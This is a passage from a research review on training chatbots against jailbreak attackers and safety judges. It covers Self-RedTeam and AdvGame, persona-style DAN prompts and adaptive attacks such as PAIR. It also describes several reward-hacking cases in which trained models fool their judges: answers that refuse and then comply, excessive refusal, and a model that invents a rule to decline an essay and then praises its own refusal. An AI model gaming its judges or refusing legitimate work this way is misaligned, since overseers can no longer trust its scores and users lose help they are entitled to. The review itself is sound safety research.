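The proof for the simplified game carries over to the real rewards if h is larger than f, as in the table above. If they are equal, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores 0, which the theorem would count as safe. Liu and colleagues also propose treating the extra rewards as limits on which strategies are allowed. One of these limits forbids the defender to refuse harmless prompts. They say the theorem then applies unchanged, but the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this limit excludes.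 The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely.

Liu and colleagues present the theorem as a description of where the game would end, without a guarantee that training gets there, and evidently it didn't. A defender can beat the one attacker it trained with and still be vulnerable to many others. By the end of training, the defender won nearly 100% of the time on harmlessness against its own attacker, yet the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still failed on 48.9% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts.

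### How much the moving attacker helped

Liu and colleagues trained five models using 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak as seed prompts, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of the prompts, and the rest went to the defender unchanged. They also trained each model to imitate some of its original answers to ordinary questions, because the game alone made it worse at conversation.

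On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, the attack success rate fell from 86.4% to 48.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless questions. However, Llama's win rate against a reference model in open-ended conversation dropped from 24.7% to 21.4%.

A fairer test of joint training compares a jointly trained defender with the same defender trained on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first for fixed-prompt training and then for joint training.

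| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0 / 24.5 | 65.5 / 53.9 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 32.8 / 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2 / 17.9 | 56.6 / 48.9 | 15.9 / 16.1 | 21.4 / 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.2 / 8.0 | 50.5 / 37.2 | 8.4 / 6.4 | 10.4 / 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 / 9.4 | 25.9 / 21.4 | 13.7 / 14.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 |

The moving attacker helped most on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the seed prompts. It also helped on WildGuardTest, which comes from WildGuard's developers. It didn't help any of these four models on DAN, a set of prompts that tell the chatbot to act as a persona without rules. Much of the improvement over the original models therefore came from training on WildGuard's labels, with or without a moving attacker.

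Joint training made the attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in joint training. The attacker trained against the frozen defender also kept the seed's harmful or harmless label in only about 60% of its rewrites, so part of its apparent success came from changing the task.

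### Did the defender learn to please WildGuard?

WildGuard supplied Self-RedTeam's rewards and scored many of its tests, so the defender might have looked safer than it was. Liu and colleagues give three arguments against this possibility.

One argument is that training with a different classifier also works. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with Qwen3Guard's labels and scored with WildGuard, it improved on 8 of 11 measures over the model trained with WildGuard's labels. It improved on 10 of 11 over the original chatbot, so the argument is stronger than the reported count of 8 suggests.

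But WildGuard is a fairly weak check on a model trained with Qwen3Guard. In Alibaba's experiment with the hybrid reward, WildGuard flagged far fewer of such a model's answers than a larger general model did. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard may miss the same responses. The result also comes from a separate training run. Using Qwen3Guard to score the models trained on WildGuard's labels would test the suspicion more directly.

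Liu and colleagues also point to tests with judges that were not used in training, in which attack programs adapt their prompts to the defender. HarmBench's classifier judged two of these programs, PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o judged X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns. For Qwen2.5-7B, success rates fell considerably for PAIR (from 30.5% to 18.5%) and AutoDAN (from 55.5% to 33.6%). X-Teaming's fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four requests out of 50 that could easily be chance.

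Their remaining argument is that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench come with fixed labels and need no classifier, and that Self-RedTeam improved on all four. However, the labels show which prompts are harmful, not whether the chatbot's new response is a refusal or a harmful answer. According to the paper, its safety tests use a "harmfulness or refusal classifier" to judge the responses. Self-RedTeam also did not improve every model, since Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

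Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), a rival team, provide better evidence in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They tested the Qwen2.5-7B model that Liu and colleagues had released, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows attack success rates (%) before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Test | Original tests, before | Original tests, after | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after |
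|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8 | 16.1 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 | 48.9 | 69.6 | 41.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 | 17.9 | 38.6 | 22.0 |
| DAN | 39.0 | 22.2 | 36.3 | 36.3 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the reduction on the first three tests was 41% to 47%, almost the same as in the original tests. If the defender had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard, these gains should have shrunk. On DAN, the improvement disappeared, although the two set-ups had given nearly the same result for the untrained model.

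WildGuard's blind spots on that kind of prompt could explain the DAN result, but the two tests differed in more than the judge. Paulus and colleagues told GPT-4o to assess harm, not refusal, so a response that declines and then complies might count as safe in one test and harmful in the other. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with Self-RedTeam's code, its DAN result as judged by GPT-4o did improve, from 49.3% to 32.3%. Most of Self-RedTeam's gains on fixed prompts seem real, but the gain on DAN for Qwen is doubtful.

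The evidence from adaptive attacks was weaker in the new tests. Paulus and colleagues also ran PAIR on the released Qwen model and found that training lowered its success rate from 45.0% to 37.2%, a relative reduction of 17%, compared with 39% in Liu and colleagues' test. Both teams used HarmBench's version of PAIR, so WildGuard's errors can't explain the difference.

### AdvGame's separate players

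Paulus and colleagues developed a competing method, AdvGame, which changes three parts of Self-RedTeam: the shared model, the zero-sum rewards and the classifier.

AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as separate models. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is unsafe by definition, and so a poor defender. Using one model for both roles can also weaken the attacker. In Self-RedTeam, the Llama attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacking role, while the Qwen attackers almost never refused. For their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues used an attacker whose safety training had been removed.

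The AdvGame paper argues that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker confuses the defender into writing gibberish, the attacker wins, but the defender learns nothing about resisting a real attack. AdvGame therefore gives each side a positive goal of its own.

| Seed prompt | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect the request | Get the defender to comply |
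| Harmless | Comply with the request | Get the defender to deflect |

Gibberish is neither compliance nor deflection, so it now earns the attacker little reward. Deflection means engaging with the user while offering only safe, related information. For a request about explosives, the judge is instructed to give top marks to an answer that explains in general terms why mining companies use them. A bare refusal gets at most 5 out of 10, which should discourage the blanket refusals that a reward for safety alone produces.

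The judge is an LLM grader, not a safety classifier. In the Qwen experiments it was Qwen2.5-32B, and in the Llama experiments it was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with its safety training removed. The seed's label determines whether the judge checks for compliance or deflection, so AdvGame still depends on the seeds being labeled correctly.

### Judging two responses side by side

For each seed, AdvGame's attacker writes two prompts. The judge first rules out any prompt that changes the seed's meaning. The defender then writes two responses to each remaining prompt, and the judge picks the better response to each. The judge then compares these winning responses to decide which prompt came closer to the attacker's goal.

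Both models learn from these choices through DPO. New prompts and responses come from a running average of each model's recent versions, which keeps a single bad update from distorting the next batch of data.

This judge is pairwise, meaning it reads two responses together, scores each from 0 to 10 and prefers the one with the higher score. A pointwise judge would score each response in a separate run. If those separate scores vary by a point either way, a response that deserves a 7 can outscore one that deserves an 8. A judge that sees both at once can apply the same standard to each and is more likely to notice the difference.

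Paulus and colleagues measured the results with GPT-4o, which had not supplied rewards during training. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam, with attack success rates of 4.7% on HarmBench, 8.5% on WildJailbreak and 10.3% on DAN. The PAIR attack succeeded on 7.2% of requests. The model still answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the results were more mixed. WildJailbreak's attack success rate fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but DAN's fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, a smaller drop than with Self-RedTeam. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues think this drop occurred because the Llama attacker wrote too few convincing examples of harmless prompts that look like attacks, which would have given the defender little chance to learn to answer them.

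Qwen2.5-7B was retrained with one part of AdvGame removed at a time to find out which parts mattered. The first three columns are attack success rates in percent, and the last measures chat quality, where higher is better.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
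| Pointwise judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No running average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

Training against an attacker that never improved worsened the results relatively little, and hardly at all on HarmBench. This fits Self-RedTeam, where a live opponent helped on some tests but not others. Switching to a pointwise judge tripled the attack success rate on HarmBench and made the chatbot less useful. In these experiments, whether the judge compared responses or scored each one separately mattered more than whether the attacker kept learning.

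During training, the pointwise version had looked better, with higher validation rewards for both attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues warn that these curves are misleading because a different judge produced the rewards in each run. A judge that gave everything higher scores would raise both curves without any change in behaviour.

They take the drop in safety as evidence that models can exploit a pointwise judge more easily. That may be right, but a judge that was merely less accurate would also have produced a worse chatbot, even if neither model had learned to exploit it. Reading a sample of highly rewarded responses would help distinguish these explanations. If the models were exploiting the judge, the same kind of undeserved high score should recur throughout the sample.

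A pairwise judge can also have blind spots. If only one of two responses uses a trick that fools the judge, that response wins and the trick spreads. Once both responses use the trick, it gives neither an advantage, but the judge still doesn't penalise it. Paulus and colleagues don't claim pairwise judging is always better, and they suggest a better-designed reward might solve part of the problem.

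They saw a similar warning sign when they replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge gave higher rewards, and they suspect this was because the models could exploit weaknesses in its judgement. A developer who chose judges by training reward alone would have picked the smaller judge and the pointwise one.

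## What happens when a model is trained hard against the classifier

Training against a judge improves a chatbot at first. With further training, the chatbot often begins to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. They then used a proxy's scores to select responses or to train the model that wrote them, and checked the results with the gold model.

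One test question asks what is full of holes but still holds water. When the proxy chose among 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. With 100 responses, it picked one about a tornado that it badly overrated, scoring it 0.90 while the gold model scored it −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, and on this one the gold score recovered when the proxy had 30,000 responses to choose from, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

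These curves depend on how far the final model has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence, the same quantity that a KL penalty limits. The average gold score was

best-of-N: quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1) ÷ N.

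Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for true quality, and the proxy's own score follows the same formula with a β of only 0.05. (These values are illustrative.)

| Responses to choose from | Distance d | Proxy's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.66 | 0.66 |

Increasing the number of responses from 148 to 60,000 raises the proxy's score by almost half and lowers true quality by a third, so a developer who sees only the proxy's scores would keep increasing the number.

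Reinforcement learning follows the same pattern over a longer distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, true quality peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls to 0.62 when d is 6.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so quality fell more slowly. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the trained model made little difference, and true quality peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 1.2 billion parameters as for one with 6 billion.

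DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

### More accurate judges are fooled less deeply

Wang (*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, 2026) studied judges that work much like safety classifiers, on a task where the correct answers are known. Wang used GRPO to train two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The judge was a frozen language model that was given the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer. It was asked whether the final answer was right, and the reward came from its scores for "yes" and "no".

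The errors that earned rewards were ordinary. In one accepted solution, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the trained model gets everything right until the last sum, where it adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. The table gives results for the smaller trained model under five of the judges.

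| Judge | AUROC before training | Wrong solutions accepted, before | Wrong solutions accepted, late in training | Test problems solved, before | Test problems solved, after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

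To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang measured depth as the increase in a judge's error rate during training divided by the largest increase possible. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, that is (0.47 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16), or 0.37. Across 12 pairings of a judge with a trained model, depth tended to be lower when the judge's initial AUROC was higher. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

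Within each family of models, the larger judge was exploited less deeply. Size predicted depth poorly across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). A more accurate judge limited the exploitation but did not stop it, since even the best one ended up accepting about half of the wrong solutions.

Wang also tested whether exploitation is faster when the trained model is strong relative to its judge. Two planned comparisons went against this idea, but 12 pairings were too few to settle it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of much larger models, found that a weaker judge led to faster exploitation. Either the judge's lower accuracy or the wider gap between model and judge could explain that result, because weakening the judge causes both.

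Wang's runs had no KL penalty, and the judges' AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. Jev, the commercial judge that Lee and colleagues used as a reward, has an AUROC of 0.95 on human-labelled chatbot responses. If more accurate harm judges are harder to exploit, as is the case for maths judges, Jev should be harder to exploit than any of Wang's judges.

### When refusing is the exploit

A model trained against a safety judge can also raise its reward by refusing too much. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward was a set of rules that strongly favoured refusals. As this reward rose, a much larger model rated the answers lower and lower.

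Larger trained models exploited the rules less. The grader classed 42.6% of a 2-billion-parameter model's answers as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. But 54.9% of the larger model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. When the reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, that share fell to 26.4%. Changing the reward helped more than increasing the model's size, as in Alibaba's experiment with the hybrid reward.

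### The set-up of the Jev experiments

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of training a model hard against a harm judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a pool of 12,000 prompts, of which 40% were harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general instructions. They ran each main reward twice, with different random seeds.

Before training, the team used 100 human-labelled examples to find the lowest confidence at which Jev was right at least 95% of the time. This was 0.93, so a response counts as confidently passed if Jev gives it a probability of harm below 0.07. A confident miss is a confidently passed response that is actually harmful.

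Two reference judges, neither of which ever supplied a reward, determined which responses were harmful. The main judge was Qwen3Guard, and only its "unsafe" verdicts counted as harmful. The other was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model.

The study tracks two measures, both limited to responses to harmful prompts:

share = confident misses ÷ responses that the reference judge calls harmful

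amount = confident misses ÷ all responses

In one Llama run, the share of Qwen3Guard-labeled harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed rose, while the number of such responses fell. In the first 50 steps, Qwen3Guard labeled 1,030 of every 10,000 responses harmful, and Jev had confidently passed 148 of those (14% of those labeled harmful and 1.48% of all responses). In the second half of training, Qwen3Guard labeled 300 of every 10,000 harmful, and Jev had confidently passed 54 of those (18% of those labeled harmful and 0.54% of all responses).

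A rise in the share of harm that Jev misses means only that training removes detected harm faster than missed harm. Lee and colleagues use the term "escape" for cases where the trained model produces a larger amount of the harm that Jev misses.

### Probabilities against 0/1 rewards

The table gives the results for Llama, with a slash separating the two seeds. The attack success rates are from HarmBench at the end of training. Before training, the rate was 28.7%.

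| Reward on harmful prompts | Amount in the first 50 steps, % | Amount in the second half, % | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48 / 1.74 | 0.54 / 1.30 | 4.0 / 15.3 |
| Jev's probability, with a helpfulness reward on other prompts | 1.25 / 1.43 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 1.7 / 3.3 |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 2.41 / 2.00 | 3.93 / 3.74 | 16.3 / 16.7 |
| Jev's probability, but GPT-4o-mini's verdict when Jev is uncertain | 1.58 / 1.65 | 2.59 / 2.27 | 2.3 / 9.7 |
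| GPT-4o-mini's verdict as 0 or 1 | 1.67 / 2.17 | 2.71 / 2.60 | 6.0 / 7.7 |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 4.0 / 6.3 |

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, including the Qwen model and three extra Llama runs with weaker or stronger training. The amount fell in all 11 by Qwen3Guard's count, with a statistically significant fall in seven, and in 10 by gpt-oss-120b's count. The share rose in nine of the 11 by Qwen3Guard's count, so a developer who tracked only the share would have rejected a reward that was working.

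Turning the same judge's probability into a 0 or 1 had the opposite effect, raising the amount by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Both increases were significant. Yet attack success on HarmBench fell by about 12 points, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before. The only sign of a problem was on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, where the score rose slightly, from 0.018 to about 0.02. Most developers would probably have accepted this model based on its benchmark results.

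One likely cause is that a 0/1 reward gives the same score to a refusal and to a harmful response that the classifier confidently labels safe. Suppose Jev gives a harmful response a 0.05 probability of harm and a plain refusal 0.01. The graded rewards are 0.95 and 0.99, so GRPO still favours the refusal slightly. Under the 0/1 reward both get 1, so GRPO favours neither.

A 0/1 reward also produces fewer but larger updates. All eight rewards were identical in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups under Jev's 0/1 verdicts, compared with 70% to 75% under its probabilities. In groups where the rewards differed, their standard deviation early in training was about 0.41 under the verdicts, compared with 0.06 under the probabilities.

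The evidence against 0/1 rewards still comes from two runs of one model. Training Llama on GPT-4o-mini's 0/1 verdicts also raised the amount, but not significantly, and training Qwen on them lowered it slightly. Lee and colleagues didn't train Qwen on Jev's 0/1 verdicts. When they later split the Llama prompts by subject, the increase was significant only for medical and mental-health questions, and gpt-oss-120b did not confirm it there.

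The benchmark results at the end of a run are even less stable. In one run with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, attack success was 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. Other seeds or another stopping point could easily change the ranking of the rewards in the last column of the table.

Training on Jev's probability alone also made the models less useful. The final Llama models won only 22.7% and 34.1% of comparisons with the original, and the Qwen models refused 47.8% and 76.9% of a set of borderline but harmless requests, up from 17.9%. Adding the helpfulness reward raised Llama's win rates to 59.4% and 53.2%, with no loss of safety. It helped Qwen less, and one run still refused 70.2% of the borderline requests.

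### Refusing first, then answering

When WildGuard was the reward, the two reference judges gave different results. Measured with Qwen3Guard, confident misses stayed near 0.2% of all responses. Measured with gpt-oss-120b, they rose in both runs, and in one run they rose significantly, from 0.95% to 2.01%. In that run, confident misses went from 10% to 66% of harmful responses, which implies that harmful responses fell from about 10% to 3% of all responses even as confident misses doubled.

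Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. StrongREJECT scores, which come from a separate grader, were also higher after training in both runs. The rise therefore seems more likely to reflect a real weakness than an oddity of gpt-oss-120b, although no person checked these responses.

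Apologies swayed several LLM graders in the same way, and a classifier that recognises refusals by their opening words would make the same mistake. The result also makes Qwen3Guard a poor choice for checking Self-RedTeam, which used WildGuard for its rewards.

### The blind spot that judges share

The judges that Lee and colleagues tested often missed the same harmful responses, so adding a second judge would help less than if their errors were unrelated. The test used 267 responses in WildGuardTest that people had labelled harmful. Thresholds were set so that each judge was uncertain about 19.4% of responses. Jev confidently missed 30 of the harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29. They shared 15 of these misses, whereas unrelated errors would give about 30 × 29 ÷ 267, or 3. WildGuard confidently missed 33 and shared 16 with Jev, where chance would give about 4.

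The judges' misses probably overlap partly because the judges learned similar ideas of harm from similar data, and partly because some of the 267 labels are wrong. Annotators agreed only moderately about which responses in this test set were harmful, and every accurate judge will appear to miss a harmless response that was labeled "harmful". The overlap alone can't show how much each cause contributes.

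Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 cut Jev's confident misses from 30 to 5, but it left 63% of all responses without a confident verdict, and a person or another system would have to judge those.

### What people found in the passed responses

The measured amounts depend on what the reference judges classify as harmful, so Lee and colleagues asked two people to label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Both runs used Jev's probability as the reward, with a stronger KL penalty than the main runs.

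| Responses | Number labelled | Harmful by the final label | Harmful by at least one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev confidently passed, Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial | 60 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Jev was uncertain | 40 | 22.5% | 30.0% |

Only eight of the 60 flagged responses were harmful according to the final label. The measured rate of confident misses counts only the 18 responses that Qwen3Guard called unsafe, and two of those were harmful. The reference judge therefore overstated the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. If that holds for the whole late period of these two runs, the measured rate of about 1% corresponds to an actual rate of only 0.1% of responses.

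The annotators disagreed so often (kappa 0.21) that this figure is uncertain too. On the 29 responses where they disagreed, the final label follows one designated annotator. Counting a response as harmful if either annotator said so gives 20 of the 60, and requiring both to say so gives none.

The audit makes it unlikely that Jev was still missing a large amount of obvious harm by the end of these runs. What it passed was mostly harmless or debatable. That conclusion applies only to two runs with Jev as the judge, and can't be extended to the runs where the amount rose or to the WildGuard runs. A human check would have been most useful for those other runs.

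The audit also can't confirm that the amount of harm fell, because all 200 responses come from the end of training. The decline is real if Qwen3Guard overstated harm by the same factor throughout, but part of it could be an artefact if Qwen3Guard overstated harm more at the start, when the responses were less like refusals.

Two more harmful responses turned up among the 98 that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had passed. Most responses to harmful prompts are plain refusals, so Lee and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the responses passed by both judges are harmful. But that is about as much harm as remains after correcting Qwen3Guard's count. Qwen3Guard may therefore have missed half of the harm that Jev missed, though this evidence rests on four responses in all.

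### Held-out judges and ensembles

A held-out judge is the easiest safeguard, but the WildGuard runs show that one may not be enough. It also helps to choose a different kind of model as the second judge, since in these runs the general model detected what the safety classifier missed.

Sometimes the chatbot can fool the held-out judge as well. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges on its scores. When a small judge gave only a score, the chatbot trained against it learned to exploit it, and gpt-oss-120b's rating of the chatbot fell. When the small judge had also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, both ratings rose together, so the gold-standard rating no longer revealed the exploitation.

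One trained Llama model, asked for 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, declined, cited an invented rule against writing essays, marked the end of its response, and then added a note praising the refusal. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave this response 9 out of 9. The trick still worked after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred the same model's creative writing to a standard competitor's about 90% of the time.

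This exploit depended partly on how closely the training judge resembled the gold-standard judge. Training against small judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did not produce outputs that fooled gpt-oss-120b. A held-out judge is therefore more informative when it shares neither training data nor a teacher with the judge that supplies the reward.

Combining several judges into one reward helps up to a point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models outperformed single ones, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs. Some exploits still worked because every member made the same error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble gave a smoother reward than a single judge, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on maths problems fell.

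Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much an ensemble is worth:

effective number of judges = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The overlap between Jev and Llama Guard 3 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.45 on harmful responses. As a rough illustration, three such judges would be worth 1.6 independent ones and ten would be worth 2.0. No number of them would be worth more than 2.2.

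Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal errors they all share. If every judge scores a harmful response too low by the same margin, the scores are identical to those for a response that deserves them. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the ensemble, such as human labels. In the coin-flip study, the near-unanimous wrong verdicts were discovered only because people had labelled the responses.

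### Stronger judges for the uncertain cases

Many developers save money by using a cheap judge for clear cases and a stronger model for uncertain ones. In the human audit, Jev's verdict was uncertain for 40 responses, nine of which were harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine, but also flagged 58% of the harmless responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and stronger model, caught eight and flagged 26% of the harmless ones.

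Training with this arrangement made Llama refuse more. It refused 49.7% and 39.3% of borderline but harmless requests in the two runs, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% when Jev's probability was the only harm reward. Attack success was not clearly better.

Harmful responses that the classifier confidently passes never reach the stronger judge, which might not catch them anyway. Lee and colleagues tested this on the ten responses that the classifier confidently passed but the final label marked as harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught the same one. The annotators had disagreed on all ten, so the stronger models may have been wrong, or they may have sided with the annotator whose judgment differed from the final label.

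Better evidence comes from a different task, grading responses against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao, 2026) compared Jev with general language models on this task. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as Jev but made most of their mistakes in the same cases. Paying for a stronger judge therefore gives less protection than its average accuracy suggests.

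### KL limits

If quality peaks at a certain distance from the starting model, stopping there would avoid the decline, but the peak is hard to find without a trusted measure of quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty made the model stop earlier but didn't change its true quality at any given distance. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest score-only judge, and the model exploited the judge at every setting. Lee and colleagues' runs with ten times the penalty and half the learning rate ended with amounts of 1.04% and 1.09%, no better on average than the main runs.

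Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the safe distance to the amount of labelled data. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, p is the fraction of possible responses that suit a given prompt, and σ is how widely true quality varies. If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, the logarithm is 7.6, so a divergence above 7.6 can't add any quality and gives the model more room to exploit errors. Ten times as many labels would raise the logarithm to 9.9 and the best possible gain by only 14%.

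The predicted shape closely fitted the experiments, which used reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The prediction covers reward models trained on preferences, so a developer can't use it to calculate a limit for a ready-made safety classifier. But it suggests that collecting more labels of the same kind is a slow way to make hard training safe.

### Refreshed judges and critics

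Updating the judge during training has more promise in theory. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers divided training into k equal stages and trained a new reward model before each one. True quality would rise by β × d × ln k. In the example where β is 0.5 and d is 6, a single update halfway would raise the final quality from 0.62 to 2.70. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that each new reward model is as reliable on the new responses as the first one was on the old. Meta applied the same logic when it repeatedly collected comparisons for Llama 2, but it had no control run without the updates.

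Switching to a vendor's newer version may not be enough to refresh the judge. When Jev's developer released an update, Lee and colleagues rescored their test responses for 14 cents. The new version had 29 confident misses instead of 30, and at least 98% of its verdicts matched the old ones. A refreshed judge needs labels for what the trained model is now writing, especially responses that the old judge confidently passed.

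*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to find such responses automatically. One model searches for weaknesses in a frozen reward model, while an auditor learns to use the reward model's internal activity to recognise responses that exploit them. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress others, but it could still miss exploits that the searching model never finds.

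Kenton and colleagues left the judge unchanged but added a critic. In their maths experiments, the model being trained also acted as the critic, arguing that a solution was wrong before the judge decided. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with rewards based on the correct answers reached 77.3%. If a response refuses and then complies, a critic could point the judge to the harmful part.

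The critic needs its own limits because it is rewarded for persuading the judge. Without a word limit, its arguments grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also cut short some legitimate objections.

### What a human audit needs

Human labeling is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on another model's harm classifications, but random sampling is a poor way to choose which responses to label late in training. If 0.1% of responses are harmful ones that the classifier confidently labels safe, a random sample of 200 has only about a one-in-five chance of including any. Lee and colleagues therefore took half of their sample from responses that a reference judge had flagged or that Jev had classified with low confidence.

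This makes the audit efficient but dependent on the reference judge, since harmful responses that both judges pass remain rare in the sample. Adding a second reference judge of a different type would bring in responses like those from the WildGuard runs, as would oversampling the forms that judges are known to misclassify, such as stories and responses that open with a refusal.

Because agreement was low (a kappa of 0.21), the developer needs more annotators per response and a clearer safety policy, as well as more responses. Doubling the sample alone would mostly give a more precise estimate of one person's reading of the rules. The annotators should also label responses from the first steps of training, mixed with later ones so that they can't tell them apart. The developer needs these labels to say whether harmful responses that the classifier confidently passed became more or less common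 by human standards.

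## Training results compared with human supervision

A fair comparison of classifier and human supervision would train two copies of the same chatbot on the same prompts under the same safety policy. Human annotators would label the responses for one copy, and a safety classifier would label them for the other. People who didn't know which copy wrote which response would then rate both for harm and needless refusals.

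The researchers would also have to decide whether to give both copies the same number of labels or the same amount of money. Using the same number would compare the quality of the labels. The same amount of money would buy at least a hundred times as many labels for the automated copy, at the 2026 prices that Lambert gives.

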